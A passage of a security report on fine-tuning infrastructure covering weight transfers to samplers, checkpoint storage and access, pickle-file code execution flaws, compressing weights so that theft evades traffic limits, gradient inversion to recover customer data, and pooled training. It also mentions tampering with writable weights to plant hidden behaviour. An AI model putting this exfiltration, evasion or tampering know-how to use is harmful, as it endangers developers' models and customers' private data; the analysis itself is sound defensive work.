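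The LoRA row looks odd, since the frozen base never changes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *FCDP* that ZeRO-3 treats all parameters alike and gathers the frozen ones again in every step. Their system gathers the frozen weights once and keeps them in host memory or spare GPU memory, which cuts LoRA traffic between nodes by more than 99 percent. When it uses host memory, it also leaves a lasting copy of the base model outside the GPUs on each node. If a LoRA job fits on two GPUs, its traffic never leaves the node.

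Training across several nodes requires a fast network. Park and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter model on two nodes and processed 14.1 examples per second over a 100-gigabit RDMA network, compared with 2.4 over 10-gigabit Ethernet. RDMA lets machines access each other's memory directly. Providers therefore have a strong reason to keep this traffic on a private network inside the cluster, and it shouldn't appear at the cluster's edge.

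Some arrangements also keep the weights from crossing between nodes. Eight GPUs with 192 GB each can hold the full 1,120 GB, so two such nodes can each keep a complete set, which is called hybrid sharding. The nodes then exchange only gradients, about 280 GB in each direction per step at 32-bit precision. Liu and colleagues' system for the Muon optimizer, however, does send weights between nodes. Muon has to process whole matrices, so the system assigns each matrix to one GPU in the cluster, which sends the updated matrix to every other node once per step.

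### Sending new weights to samplers

In reinforcement learning, a model should learn from answers generated by a recent version of itself. Many systems generate these answers on separate GPUs, called samplers or rollout workers, which run ordinary inference software and need new weights after every update or every few updates. Fireworks' customers can choose either schedule, according to Fireworks' *WeightSyncer*.

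The largest models are so big that moving their weights is a serious engineering problem. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and takes up 2.05 TB in bf16. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPUs in one production workload stood idle during weight transfers for up to 27 percent of the running time.

Several groups have published transfer times. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used by the search company Perplexity. *Checkpoint Engine* is Moonshot's software. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares three routes for the same model. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) adds direct transfers to the popular inference program vLLM. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) covers a smaller model.

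| Source | What moves | Route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licker and colleagues | Kimi K2, from 256 training GPUs to 128 samplers | Direct, GPU to GPU | 1.2 s |
| *Checkpoint Engine* | Kimi K2, to thousands of GPUs | Broadcast or direct | about 20 s |
| LMSYS | Kimi K2 in 8 bits, about 1 TB | Direct, from host memory | 7.2 s |
| LMSYS | The same | Broadcast from a few GPUs | 53 s |
| LMSYS | The same | Through disk | several minutes |
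| Hao and colleagues | Kimi K2 in bf16 to four sampler groups, 7.9 TB | Direct, GPU to GPU | 7.5 s |
| *FlashNext-RL* | 260 GB in bf16 to six samplers | Broadcast from one GPU | 15–18 s |

The set-ups differ too much to rank, but the network is rarely the bottleneck. In *FlashNext-RL*, two nodes exchange data at about 390 GB/s, so the weights take 0.7 seconds to reach each receiving node. The rest of the time goes into gathering, converting and loading them. A thief who only wants the file can do most of that work later.

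Many systems now send much less data because most small updates to the 32-bit master weights are lost when the weights are rounded to bf16. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of reinforcement learning. At each synchronization, more than 99 percent of the master weights changed, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the bf16 weights did. The trainer can therefore send a delta, which lists the positions and new values of the bf16 weights that changed. Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average delta of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB checkpoint.

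Sending only the changed values saves little for adapters. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) found that about 61 percent of the bf16 values in a 139.5 MB rank-64 adapter changed between updates, so sending only the changes saved 16 percent. Rounding hides so few of the updates probably because adapter values are small and LoRA learning rates are high. Adapters are also small enough to send whole.

Once updates are small, the samplers don't have to be near the trainer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model with a trainer that uploaded the changes to a shared Amazon S3 bucket after every step, using all of the training cluster's outgoing bandwidth. Clusters in the US and Europe, running on Fireworks, downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026)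 presents open-source software for the same method and tests it with a trainer and a sampler that share no network. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a trainer that sends weights over the internal network straight to the sampling GPUs, bypassing host memory and remote storage. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) supports both direct transfer and shared storage, using shared storage only between clusters.

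### Spotting unusual traffic

Traffic volume inside the cluster is a poor way to detect weight theft. Copying the 140 GB model adds about 2 percent to the 6.3 TB that the GPUs exchange in a single step, and about one part in 45,000 to the traffic over a run of 1,000 steps. At 390 GB/s, the copy takes less than half a second.

The pattern of traffic is more useful than its volume, since the same GPUs exchange the same amounts with the same partners at every step. In Licker and colleagues' system, a controller decides at the start which training GPU will send which weights to which sampler, and the schedule never changes. A transfer to any other machine would stand out if the provider recorded which machines communicate. RDMA transfers bypass the operating system, so security software that watches ordinary network connections on the host would probably miss them. The provider therefore needs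 records from the network cards or switches.

How hard it is to keep weights from leaving the cluster depends on the job. A supervised job has little reason to send bulk data out if its checkpoints go to storage in the same data center, so the provider could limit outgoing traffic tightly. At 1 MB/s, stealing 140 GB of weights would take 39 hours. The same limit does little to protect a LoRA adapter, since the 414 MB adapter for this model could be stolen in seven minutes.

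Reinforcement learning with distant samplers makes a tight limit on traffic impossible. In Fireworks' example, deltas cut the traffic over 50 steps by about 94 percent, which is consistent with sending a full copy roughly every 25 steps. The remaining legitimate traffic is still about 3 TiB, three times the size of the model. In Hugging Face's design, a thief could also take the weights from the bucket instead of the training cluster. Any number of samplers can read from the bucket, and the trainer doesn't know how many there are, so someone with a stolen access token looks like one more sampler. To catch this, the provider would have to check the bucket's access log for which identities download the files and from where.

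### Kinds of checkpoint and their sizes

Checkpoints saved to storage last longer than network traffic. Fireworks' *Dedicated Training* divides checkpoints by purpose. A sampler snapshot contains only weights and is used to update the machines that generate text. Resumable state contains weights and optimizer state, so an interrupted job can continue. A promotable checkpoint is a complete set of weights that the customer can register as a finished model and deploy.

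Sampler snapshots can be full or delta. According to Fireworks' *Saving and Loading*, a delta records the bitwise difference from an earlier full snapshot. Unchanged weights give zeros, which compress well. A sampler that already has the full snapshot can apply the delta to recover the new weights exactly. The delta is useless without that snapshot, and Fireworks doesn't let customers promote a delta to a model. In full fine-tuning, Fireworks' software saves a full snapshot first and deltas after that. With LoRA, it always saves the whole adapter.

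The table estimates the sizes for the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming that resumable state holds the 32-bit master weights and both moments.

| Saved file | Full fine-tuning | Rank-16 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler snapshot, full | 140 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Sampler snapshot, delta | 3–14 GB | not used |
| Resumable state | 840 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Promotable checkpoint | 140 GB | 0.4 GB |

The range for deltas comes from two Fireworks figures. Fireworks says in its documentation that deltas are about ten times smaller than a full snapshot, but its example above works out to about 2 percent of the model. It also lists a full snapshot of an 8-billion-parameter model at about 16 GB, which matches two bytes per parameter.

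For closed models, the more important difference is that every full snapshot from full fine-tuning is a complete copy of a model nearly identical to the developer's secret one, while a store of LoRA checkpoints doesn't contain the base model unless the provider also saves merged versions there.

### Why jobs save often, and where

The usual reason to save checkpoints during training is hardware failure, but this matters less for small jobs. Meta's Llama 3 report lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. If failures are proportional to the number of GPUs, a 16-GPU job would have one about every four months. That may be why Fireworks leaves periodic saving off by default. Its *Checkpoints and Resume* says a job can't resume from an intermediate step unless the customer turns periodic saving on.

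Customers on shared machines have a more immediate reason to save checkpoints often. According to Fireworks' *Serverless Training*, if the shared trainer unloads a run, any changes to the adapter and optimizer state since the last save are lost. Fireworks keeps these resumable checkpoints for about 30 days and doesn't charge for the storage, so customers have little reason to save less often. In reinforcement learning, saving is part of the training loop, and a job may write a sampler snapshot after every step.

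A full fine-tuning job that saves its resumable state every 100 steps writes 8.4 TB in 1,000 steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that deletes old files automatically but by default keeps the 100 latest deltas and the ten latest full checkpoints, any one of which would give a thief the whole model. For a model of 7 billion parameters, these files take up to 151 GB, nearly eleven times the size of the model.

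Checkpoint files usually go to object storage, a cloud service that stores files in buckets and controls access by account or token. Fireworks saves sampler weights to Google's object storage and lets customers who run their own trainer upload checkpoints to a shared bucket. In large jobs, each GPU writes its own part of the checkpoint. AWS's *Checkpointing and Fine-Tuning a Model with Model Parallelism* describes a folder with separate model and optimizer files for each part. Combining the parts into one file takes a lot of computation, so AWS's *Checkpointing using SMP* recommends doing it only for export.

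A single server can load a model with one read-only account, but the steps of a training job need more than that. The table lists the minimum access that a workflow like Fireworks' requires, though providers may well grant more.

| Identity | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Training hosts | Base model, resumable state | Snapshots and resumable state |
| Sampling hosts | Sampler snapshots | Nothing in storage |
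| Promotion service | Promotable checkpoints | The customer's list of deployable models |
| Cleanup service | File names and dates | Deletions |

Every training host needs write access to checkpoint storage because they all upload at once, but none needs write access to the store that holds the original base model. If the provider uses one broad credential for both stores, a compromised job could replace the base model that other customers' jobs will load.

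### Tampering

An attacker who can read weights can steal them, and one who can also write them can change the model, for example by adding a hidden behaviour, which the customer may then deploy. RAND's catalogue of attacks mainly covers theft, so it fits serving machines better than training machines.

Tampering is especially hard to notice in full fine-tuning. Nearly all the master weights change at every step, so the provider can compare a saved file only with what the trainer wrote. LoRA is easier to check because the job should leave the base model unchanged. The provider can compute a cryptographic hash of the base model, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes, before and after the job and compare the two hashes. Undetected changes are then possible only in the adapter.

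If each delta builds on the last, an altered delta affects every later version until the next full snapshot. Fireworks uses checksums to confirm that samplers have rebuilt the weights exactly. These catch transmission errors, but if an attacker can replace both the file and its checksum, the samplers will accept the altered version. A signature would prevent this only if the training host could not access the signing key.

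Direct transfers give training hosts write access to memory as well as storage. In Licker and colleagues' system, each sampling GPU registers its memory and passes the address and access key to the trainer, which then writes new weights directly into that memory. The sampling machine takes no part in the transfer and isn't notified of it. This is much of why the update takes only 1.2 seconds, but it also means an attacker on a training host could replace the weights the samplers are running. The risk stays within the job if those samplers serve only that job, and grows if the provider also uses them to answer other customers' requests.

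### Checkpoint files that run code

Besides changing the model, an altered checkpoint can run an attacker's code when it is opened. PyTorch's traditional file format (usually .pt or .pth) uses pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include function calls. On a training host, the attacker's code would have the permissions of the training process, which holds the weights in memory and has credentials for the checkpoint store.

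PyTorch's main defence against malicious files is a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, which accepts only numerical arrays and a short list of simple objects. In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a crafted file run code even in this mode. Version 2.6, released that January, had already fixed the flaw and made restricted mode the default. In January 2026, another advisory, CVE-2026-24747, described a way for a crafted file to corrupt memory in restricted mode, and possibly run code, in versions before 2.10. Restricted mode is well worth using, but given these flaws, it isn't reliable enough to justify opening files from strangers on a machine that holds secret weights.

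Training frameworks have had their own flaws, often because they load some files without the restricted mode. LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool, loaded an auxiliary part of the model this way (CVE-2025-53002). The training code in Hugging Face's Transformers library did the same with the saved state of the random number generator when a job resumed (CVE-2026-1839), though this flaw mattered only with PyTorch versions before 2.6. In both cases the risk came from a small side file, which a provider might overlook if it checked only the main weights. NVIDIA also warned in June 2025 that malicious files could make its Megatron-LM training software run code.

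The safer formats store only data. A safetensors file has a header that lists each array's name, shape and position, along with some text labels, followed by raw numbers. Loading it doesn't run any code from the file. Hugging Face uses this format for both its full snapshots and its deltas, and it is now standard for published weights. The optimizer's moments are also arrays and could be stored the same way. Training software has been slower to change because resumable state also includes step counters, settings and other Python objects, which a general-purpose format saves without extra work. AWS's model-parallel library, for example, uses .pt files for the model, the optimizer and any extra data the customer wants to keep.

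Pickle checkpoints are a risk even for a provider that loads only its own, because the training hosts can write to the checkpoint store, and so can anyone who steals their credentials. An attacker who alters a pickle file there can run code on the machine that loads it when a job resumes. That machine also has the base model in memory, so the attacker could go from a store of LoRA adapters, which contains no secret base weights, to the base model. With a data-only format, the attacker could still damage the adapter but would have to find another way into the host.

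## What a thief gains from full-precision weights, gradients and optimizer state

A fully fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB in the 8-bit format a server might use, while the master weights and optimizer moments in its training job take up 840 GB. A thief can run the model with only the 70 GB copy. Also stealing the training state is worthwhile only if it gives the thief a model that performs better than the 8-bit copy, makes further training easier, or reveals the customer's training examples.

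### How much a rounded copy loses

In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), Kurtic and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 lost little or no accuracy, and that 4-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit integers. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a comparison of published scores, puts 8-bit versions of five models within 0.77 points of bf16 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Three models with 4-bit weights lost 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU and up to about 4 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

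The conversion method can matter more than the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3 percent in bf16, 92.1 percent in 4 bits and 65.1 percent in one 8-bit version.

Rounding errors can also do more harm in long tasks than in exam questions. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma and Qwen models as customer-service agents in 16, 8 and 4 bits, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks per domain. No model's score changed significantly. But on the telecom tasks, 38.3 percent of 4-bit Gemma 4 31B's tool calls were to tools it didn't have, up from 19.5 percent in 16 bits. The benchmark allows ten failed calls, so the agent usually had time to recover. When the limit was two, the gap in success rates between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7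 points. The 8-bit version had no such problem on these tasks, and neither did the 4-bit Qwen 3.6 models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents. Their final accuracy barely changed in 4 bits, but one model, Devstral, tried its tool on only 21 to 27 percent of problems, down from 42 percent.

Losses on long tasks become obvious below 4 bits, at least with ordinary methods. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, 113 programming tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls. One published 3-bit version scored 96.9 percent on competition mathematics, against 97.7 for bf16, but solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. Kim made better versions by measuring the rounding error on text that the model itself had written while working as an agent. At 3 and 2.5 bits per weight they solved 47 and 46 tasks, against 44 for bf16, a difference too small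 to separate them with one attempt per task. At 2 bits the model solved 33. The 2.5-bit file is 8.4 GB, while the original, which also handles images, is 55.6 GB.

Kim's method compares the rounded model with the bf16 original throughout, so a thief can make a better small version from the bf16 copy on a training machine than from a served copy. The advantage is slight if the provider already serves a good 8-bit version.

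### What the 32-bit master copy adds

The master copy of a weight differs from the bf16 working copy by at most half a bf16 step, which is about 0.002 for weights between 0.5 and 1. The customer tested the model with the rounded weights, so the extra digits matter only for further training.

A thief who wants to train the model further can extend each 16-bit weight to 32 bits with zeros and use the result as a new master copy. Fine-tuning jobs on open-weight models do this routinely, since developers usually publish the weights in 16 bits or fewer. The thief loses any accumulated updates that were still too small to move a weight to the next bf16 value. In reinforcement learning, these could be a fair part of the recent updates, but the model that the customer tested lacked them too.

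Even much coarser copies of the weights can still be trained. QLoRA trains adapters on a base model rounded to 4 bits, and a study of weight theft has reduced precision much further.

### Compressing a model in order to steal it

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how small a copy of a model's weights can get if nobody needs to run it in compressed form. The paper assumes that a thief has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but that the provider limits and inspects outgoing traffic, so the time the theft takes is proportional to the size of the copy. It also assumes a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability 0.999ᵀ. Shortening a theft from 320 days to 10 would raise the chance of success from 73 percent to 99 percent. This calculation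 leaves out the possibility that a more active thief is easier to catch.

Their compression replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries from a short list of typical groups. This damages the model, so the thief repairs it by training it on ordinary text. The table gives MMLU scores after repair. For comparison, it includes AQLM, an established method of shrinking models for inference.

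| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Original MMLU | Compressed and repaired | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

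Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression without a loss in performance. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, and the 1.6-point drop on MMLU understates the damage. The model's loss on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points at 1.52 bits, nearly half of its margin over guessing. Its repair used 50 million tokens of training, against one billion for the smaller model, so the experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. Even one billion tokens is about 0.01 percent of Qwen2's original training data. Randomly chosen weights given the same training scored 25.6, about what guessing gives on four-option questions, so the repair didn't simply reteach the model everything, and the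 compressed file had kept most of what the smaller model knew.

The paper's most alarming figure, a possible 160-fold compression of Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, is an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low, and ran no evaluations on Llama 3 models. Small differences in the weights don't guarantee a working model. When the researchers compressed and retrained a model with 70 million parameters, its loss began to climb steeply at around 0.5 to 0.6 bits per parameter. Testing the claim that larger models compress better therefore requires measuring what a large model can still do after compression and retraining.

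Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress, with little success. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens with a penalty on correlations between the rows of its weight matrices, which made it 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They had better results with a watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

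### Why a large master copy protects little

The size of a compressed copy is the number of parameters times the number of bits stored for each, whatever the format of the original. At 4 bits, 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB, whether compressed from the 280 GB master copy or the 140 GB working copy. At 1.15 bits, they take up 10 GB.

RAND points out that large files are hard to steal unnoticed, so the protection depends on the size of the smallest useful copy. At 1 MB/s, transferring the bf16 model takes 39 hours, a 4-bit copy 10 hours, and a 1.15-bit copy less than three. A provider that raised its alarm only after 280 GB had left, because the job holds its weights in 32 bits, would miss all three. Compression takes computing power, which a provider might notice on a machine with a predictable workload, but Brown and colleagues did not include it in their model.

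### The value of optimizer state

The two moments take up 560 GB in the 70-billion-parameter job. A thief could use them to resume the training but not to run the model. A customer's job normally starts with both moments at zero, so they hold nothing from the developer's original training run.

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), a model with 405 million parameters continued training on 40 billion tokens of new text, once with its old optimizer moments and once without them. The two runs differed slightly at first and ended at about the same loss. The old moments decay as training continues. With the experiment's settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, they make up less than 0.0044 percent of the current moments after 1,000 steps. With Kingma and Ba's default of β₂ = 0.999, 37 percent of the old second moment remains after 1,000 steps, so losing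 the moments could make more difference in a job with that setting, though probably for a limited time.

Dropping the moments can make Adam's updates too large if the job keeps its old step count. Adam corrects for moments that start at zero, but late in training this correction has almost no effect. With the default settings, the first update after the moments are dropped is 0.1 / √0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same, the updates grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) traces sudden jumps in the loss to this effect, in a method that removes weights from training and brings them back later. A thief who starts a new job avoids the problem because the step count also resets to zero, which restores the correction.

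Other experiments suggest that training recovers quickly from missing or unsuitable moments. *SPAM* (2025) proposes resetting both moments at regular intervals to remove the effect of unusually large gradients, then raising the learning rate gradually over the next 150 steps. *COPUS* (2026) changes the batch size during training, which leaves the second moment on the wrong scale. The loss jumps, then recovers within a few steps. Stealing 560 GB of moments would probably save a thief a few hundred steps of training. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning or a model near the size of today's leading ones, so the estimate is less certain in those cases.

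The moments do carry information about the customer's data. Someone who obtains the first moment, the running mean of the gradients, at two consecutive steps can recover the newest gradient, apart from rounding, as

*g*ₜ = (*m*ₜ − β₁ *m*ₜ₋₁) / (1 − β₁)

Checkpoints 100 steps apart don't allow this, but a job that saves its full state after every step does.

The second moment averages squared gradients, so it loses their signs but still shows which parameters have received any gradient. In many models, each token has its own row in an input table, and that row gets a gradient only when the token appears in the training text. After full fine-tuning, the rows with a nonzero second moment would identify the tokens in the customer's data. This doesn't work if the model uses the same table for input and output, or if a LoRA job leaves the table frozen. The list would contain no sentences, but an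 unusual product name or drug code might stand out. These conclusions follow from Adam's formulas, but the published attacks described below used gradients and weight changes.

### Recovering text from gradients

A thief may be able to reconstruct a customer's examples from a stolen gradient, because the job computed the gradient from those examples. This is called gradient inversion, and researchers study it mainly in federated learning, where, for example, hospitals each train a shared model on their own records and send only gradients to a central server. A gradient adds nothing to a stolen copy of the model, since the optimizer usually applies it to the weights moments after the job computes it.

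Gradient inversion matters for an attacker who sees only part of the job, such as the traffic between two nodes. An intruder with full control of a training host wouldn't need it, because the training examples are already in that machine's memory. Gradient inversion also requires the model's current weights. For an open-weight base model, these are public at the start of the job, but for a closed one the attacker has to steal them as well.

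The attack relies on a property of matrix multiplication. Suppose a batch contains *T* tokens, and *X* holds one vector per token as its rows. A layer multiplies them by its weights *W* to get *Y* = *XW*. The gradient for *W* is

∂*L*/∂*W* = *X*ᵀ × ∂*L*/∂*Y*

so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If the batch has 500 tokens and the vectors have 4,096 dimensions, all the columns lie in a subspace of at most 500 dimensions. The tokens in the batch lie in that subspace too, and a token that wasn't in the batch almost certainly doesn't.

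*DAGER* (2024) turned this into an attack. It tests every token in the model's vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer and keeps those that fit. It then uses the second layer's gradient to put them in order, extending each sequence one token at a time. This works because each position in a typical language model doesn't depend on later positions.

The number of tokens in the batch limits the attack. Once it reaches the width of the model, the gradient's columns can fill the whole space and every token passes the test. On Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096, *DAGER* recovered batches of 128 short texts almost perfectly. On GPT-2, with a width of 768, it mostly failed at the same batch size. For Llama 3.1 70B, with a width of 8,192, the limit would be four examples of 2,048 tokens. Many customer jobs process more than that in each step. However, someone watching the network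 while the GPUs add up their gradients might see each GPU's share separately, and each share comes from only a few examples.

Later attacks relax some of the conditions. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a search that gradually moves candidate token vectors toward the subspaces in the first 15 layers, which works better with imprecise gradients. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets larger batches of longer texts. It uses a language model to build natural-sounding candidate sentences, then looks for the few sentences whose gradients add up to the stolen gradient. The table gives the overlap between recovered and original text, where 100 is a perfect match. *SOMP*'s figures use a stricter measure that also counts word order.

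| Model | Batch | *DAGER* | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2 7B | 128 short texts | 98–99.7 | not tested |
| GPT-2 | 128 short texts | 0–30 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 4B, 32-bit gradients | 8 texts of 16 tokens | 85.8 | 92.2 (*TIGER*) |
| Gemma 3 4B, bf16 gradients | 4 texts of 16 tokens | 0 | 94.5 (*TIGER*) |
| GPT-J 6B | 8 film reviews | 39.2 | 73.5 (*SOMP*) |
| GPT-J 6B | 16 film reviews | 31.6 | 76.4 (*SOMP*) |

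The bf16 row matters for customer jobs because they usually compute gradients in that format. *DAGER* reports overlap above 99 percent with 16-bit versions of two Llama models, but Kalikman and colleagues found that the attack recovered nothing from bf16 gradients on Gemma. The results may differ because of the test's tolerances, which the attacker has to set. Either way, lower precision is no defence, since *TIGER* lost less than five points.

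Adding random noise protects the text better, but only partly. Kalikman and colleagues tested noise levels too low to harm training. At the highest level, *TIGER*'s overlap for a single text of 16 tokens fell from 98.8 to 71.1, and for a batch of eight it fell to 19.4. Their attacks on Gemma covered at most 128 tokens in total, far fewer than a typical training batch.

An attacker can learn far less from LoRA gradients. The gradient for the matrix *A* has only *r* rows, so it contains at most *r* different weighted sums of the token vectors. At rank 16, the basic attack works only if the whole batch contains 16 tokens or fewer, about one sentence. In the first step that gradient is zero, because *B* is still zero. *DAGER* did recover about 95 percent of the text from a LoRA job on LLaMa-2, but at rank 256.

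*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets past the rank limit by combining the gradients of adapters in several layers. It assumes a malicious server that gives the victim an altered base model and altered adapters, designed to pass the token vectors through almost unchanged. The altered model is no longer good at its task, which a customer who checked the results would probably notice. In a hosted service, an attacker able to replace the base model on a training host could usually read the examples there as well, so the attack is a much greater threat to federated learning than to a provider's own machines.

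### Inferring training data from changes in the weights

Checkpoints are easier to steal than gradients because they stay in storage, and the difference between two checkpoints is the sum of the updates between them. *DAGER* also worked on such differences, recovering about 95 percent of the text after GPT-2 was trained for ten passes over 16 short film reviews in batches of four. That was an easy case, with very little text and many passes over it. A customer's job with thousands of examples would be harder to attack because it soon has more tokens than the model's width. Adam adds to the difficulty by dividing each weight's update by a different number, which disturbs the simple structure that the attack needs.

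With larger datasets, the weights can still reveal what kind of text the customer used. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by someone who has the model before and after fine-tuning, but no other checkpoints. The attack uses the fine-tuned model to label each text in a large public collection and computes the gradient that the text would produce. It then picks texts one at a time so that their combined gradients point from the old weights toward the new ones.

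They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples of a news-sorting task and used the method to choose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80 percent of news items correctly, compared with 65.6 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, accuracy was 60 percent with the chosen passages, 40 percent with random ones and 88 percent with the real data. When Llama 3.2 3B learned to continue web documents, the chosen texts lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 reached with the real data.

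The attacker gets a useful substitute for the customer's dataset, but the chosen texts were hardly closer in meaning to the real ones than random texts were. On the news task, their average distance from the real texts was 1.07, against 1.11 for random texts and 0.685 in a separate check that used real examples. Morris and colleagues found that the results improved when the public collection contained some of the real examples, so the method may help confirm that a customer trained on a particular leaked or published dataset, but private records that appear nowhere else are much safer from it.

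For an open-weight model, the weights from before fine-tuning are public, so a thief needs only one copy of the finished model to carry out Morris and colleagues' attack. Stolen checkpoints would also provide the real intermediate versions, which Morris and colleagues had to estimate by drawing a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Their method uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, which LoRA usually leaves frozen, so it would need changes to work with an adapter.

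The table starts from a stolen 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and shows what each other kind of state would add.

| State | Size | Added value for copying the model | Added value for learning customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bf16 working weights | 140 GB | Small: a better source for new compressed versions | Very little |
| 32-bit master weights | 280 GB | Very little: a slightly more exact point to resume training | Very little |
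| Both moments | 560 GB | Probably a few hundred steps of training | Some: traces of recent gradients and, in some models, a list of tokens used |
| Gradients from one step, full fine-tuning | 140 GB | None | High for small batches, much lower once the tokens outnumber the model's width |
| Gradients from one step, rank-16 LoRA | 0.4 GB | None | Very little: about 16 tokens per batch with the basic attack |
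| Earlier full snapshots | 140 GB each | Very little if the thief has the final model | Moderate: helps find similar public text, and more if the job saves every few steps |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.4 GB | High if the thief has only the base model | Uncertain: the method of Morris and colleagues doesn't apply directly |

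## Shared pools or whole machines: where providers run customer jobs

Someone who breaks into a training machine can take whatever is in its memory, so the damage depends on how many customers share it. A pooled trainer keeps one frozen base model loaded and trains adapters for several customers at once, while a dedicated trainer runs a single customer's job until it ends. Companies that sell pooled training describe it openly, since it explains their low prices. The owners of closed models say much less about where their customers' jobs run.

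### Tinker's clock cycle

Thinking Machines explains the inner workings of Tinker to help customers write faster programs. Tinker assigns each new job to a worker pool, the shared group of machines described earlier, which repeats its operations in clock cycles. For a single customer, a training step goes like this:

1. The customer's program sends a batch of examples with `forward_backward` and sends `optim_step` right after it, without waiting for a reply.
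2. Both requests wait until the pool starts its next cycle.
3. The pool runs the examples through the frozen base model and the customer's adapter, along with whatever other customers have sent.
4. The backward pass computes a gradient for each adapter from its own customer's examples.
5. The optimizer updates the adapters, and the pool returns the results.

A program that waits for its gradients before requesting the update takes three cycles for the same step, because the gradients arrive just after the next cycle has started and the update waits for the one after that. A program that sends both requests together still typically uses two cycles per step if it waits for each batch to finish before sending the next.

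A cycle takes as long for a customer with a small batch as for one with a large batch, although Thinking Machines charges only for the computation each customer uses. Requests for generated text also slow down when the service is busy. A request that normally takes a minute can take much longer, so Thinking Machines tells customers not to set their own time limits. Customers can therefore notice how busy the service is, but not what other customers are doing.

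Pooling works because adapters from different customers can share most of the arithmetic. For an input *x* from customer *k*, a layer computes

*y* = *Wx* + (α / *r*) × *B*ₖ*A*ₖ*x*

The first term uses the same weights *W* for everyone, so the GPUs can process all the customers' examples in one large multiplication. Only the second term differs between customers, and in the earlier rank-16 example it takes less than 0.5% as many multiplications as the first. In the backward pass, *A*ₖ and *B*ₖ receive gradients only from customer *k*'s examples, and the optimizer keeps separate moments for each adapter. The software must track which example belongs to which adapter, or it will train one customer's adapter on another's data.

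Sharing the first term requires everyone in the batch to use the same base model. Thinking Machines doesn't say how it assigns base models to pools, but in a similar system, SkyRL tx, each engine supports one base model and many adapters. Moritz and Griggs (2025) released SkyRL tx as open-source software with which a company can run a Tinker-like service on its own hardware. An API server receives requests from different users, and a database queues them and keeps records of models and checkpoints. An engine then combines requests across users into batches, and a worker runs the forward and backward passes and holds the optimizer states. Moritz and Griggs called the first version experimental.

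SkyRL tx's developers describe it as an inference engine that can also run backward passes, and they see an advantage in using one engine for both training and serving. The provider would have less software to maintain, could avoid resource-intensive checkpoint transfers between machines, and would remove much of the weight traffic that reinforcement learning creates. However, machines answering users' requests would also hold gradients, optimizer state and training examples, and would need code that can change adapters.

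### Pools at Fireworks and Weights & Biases

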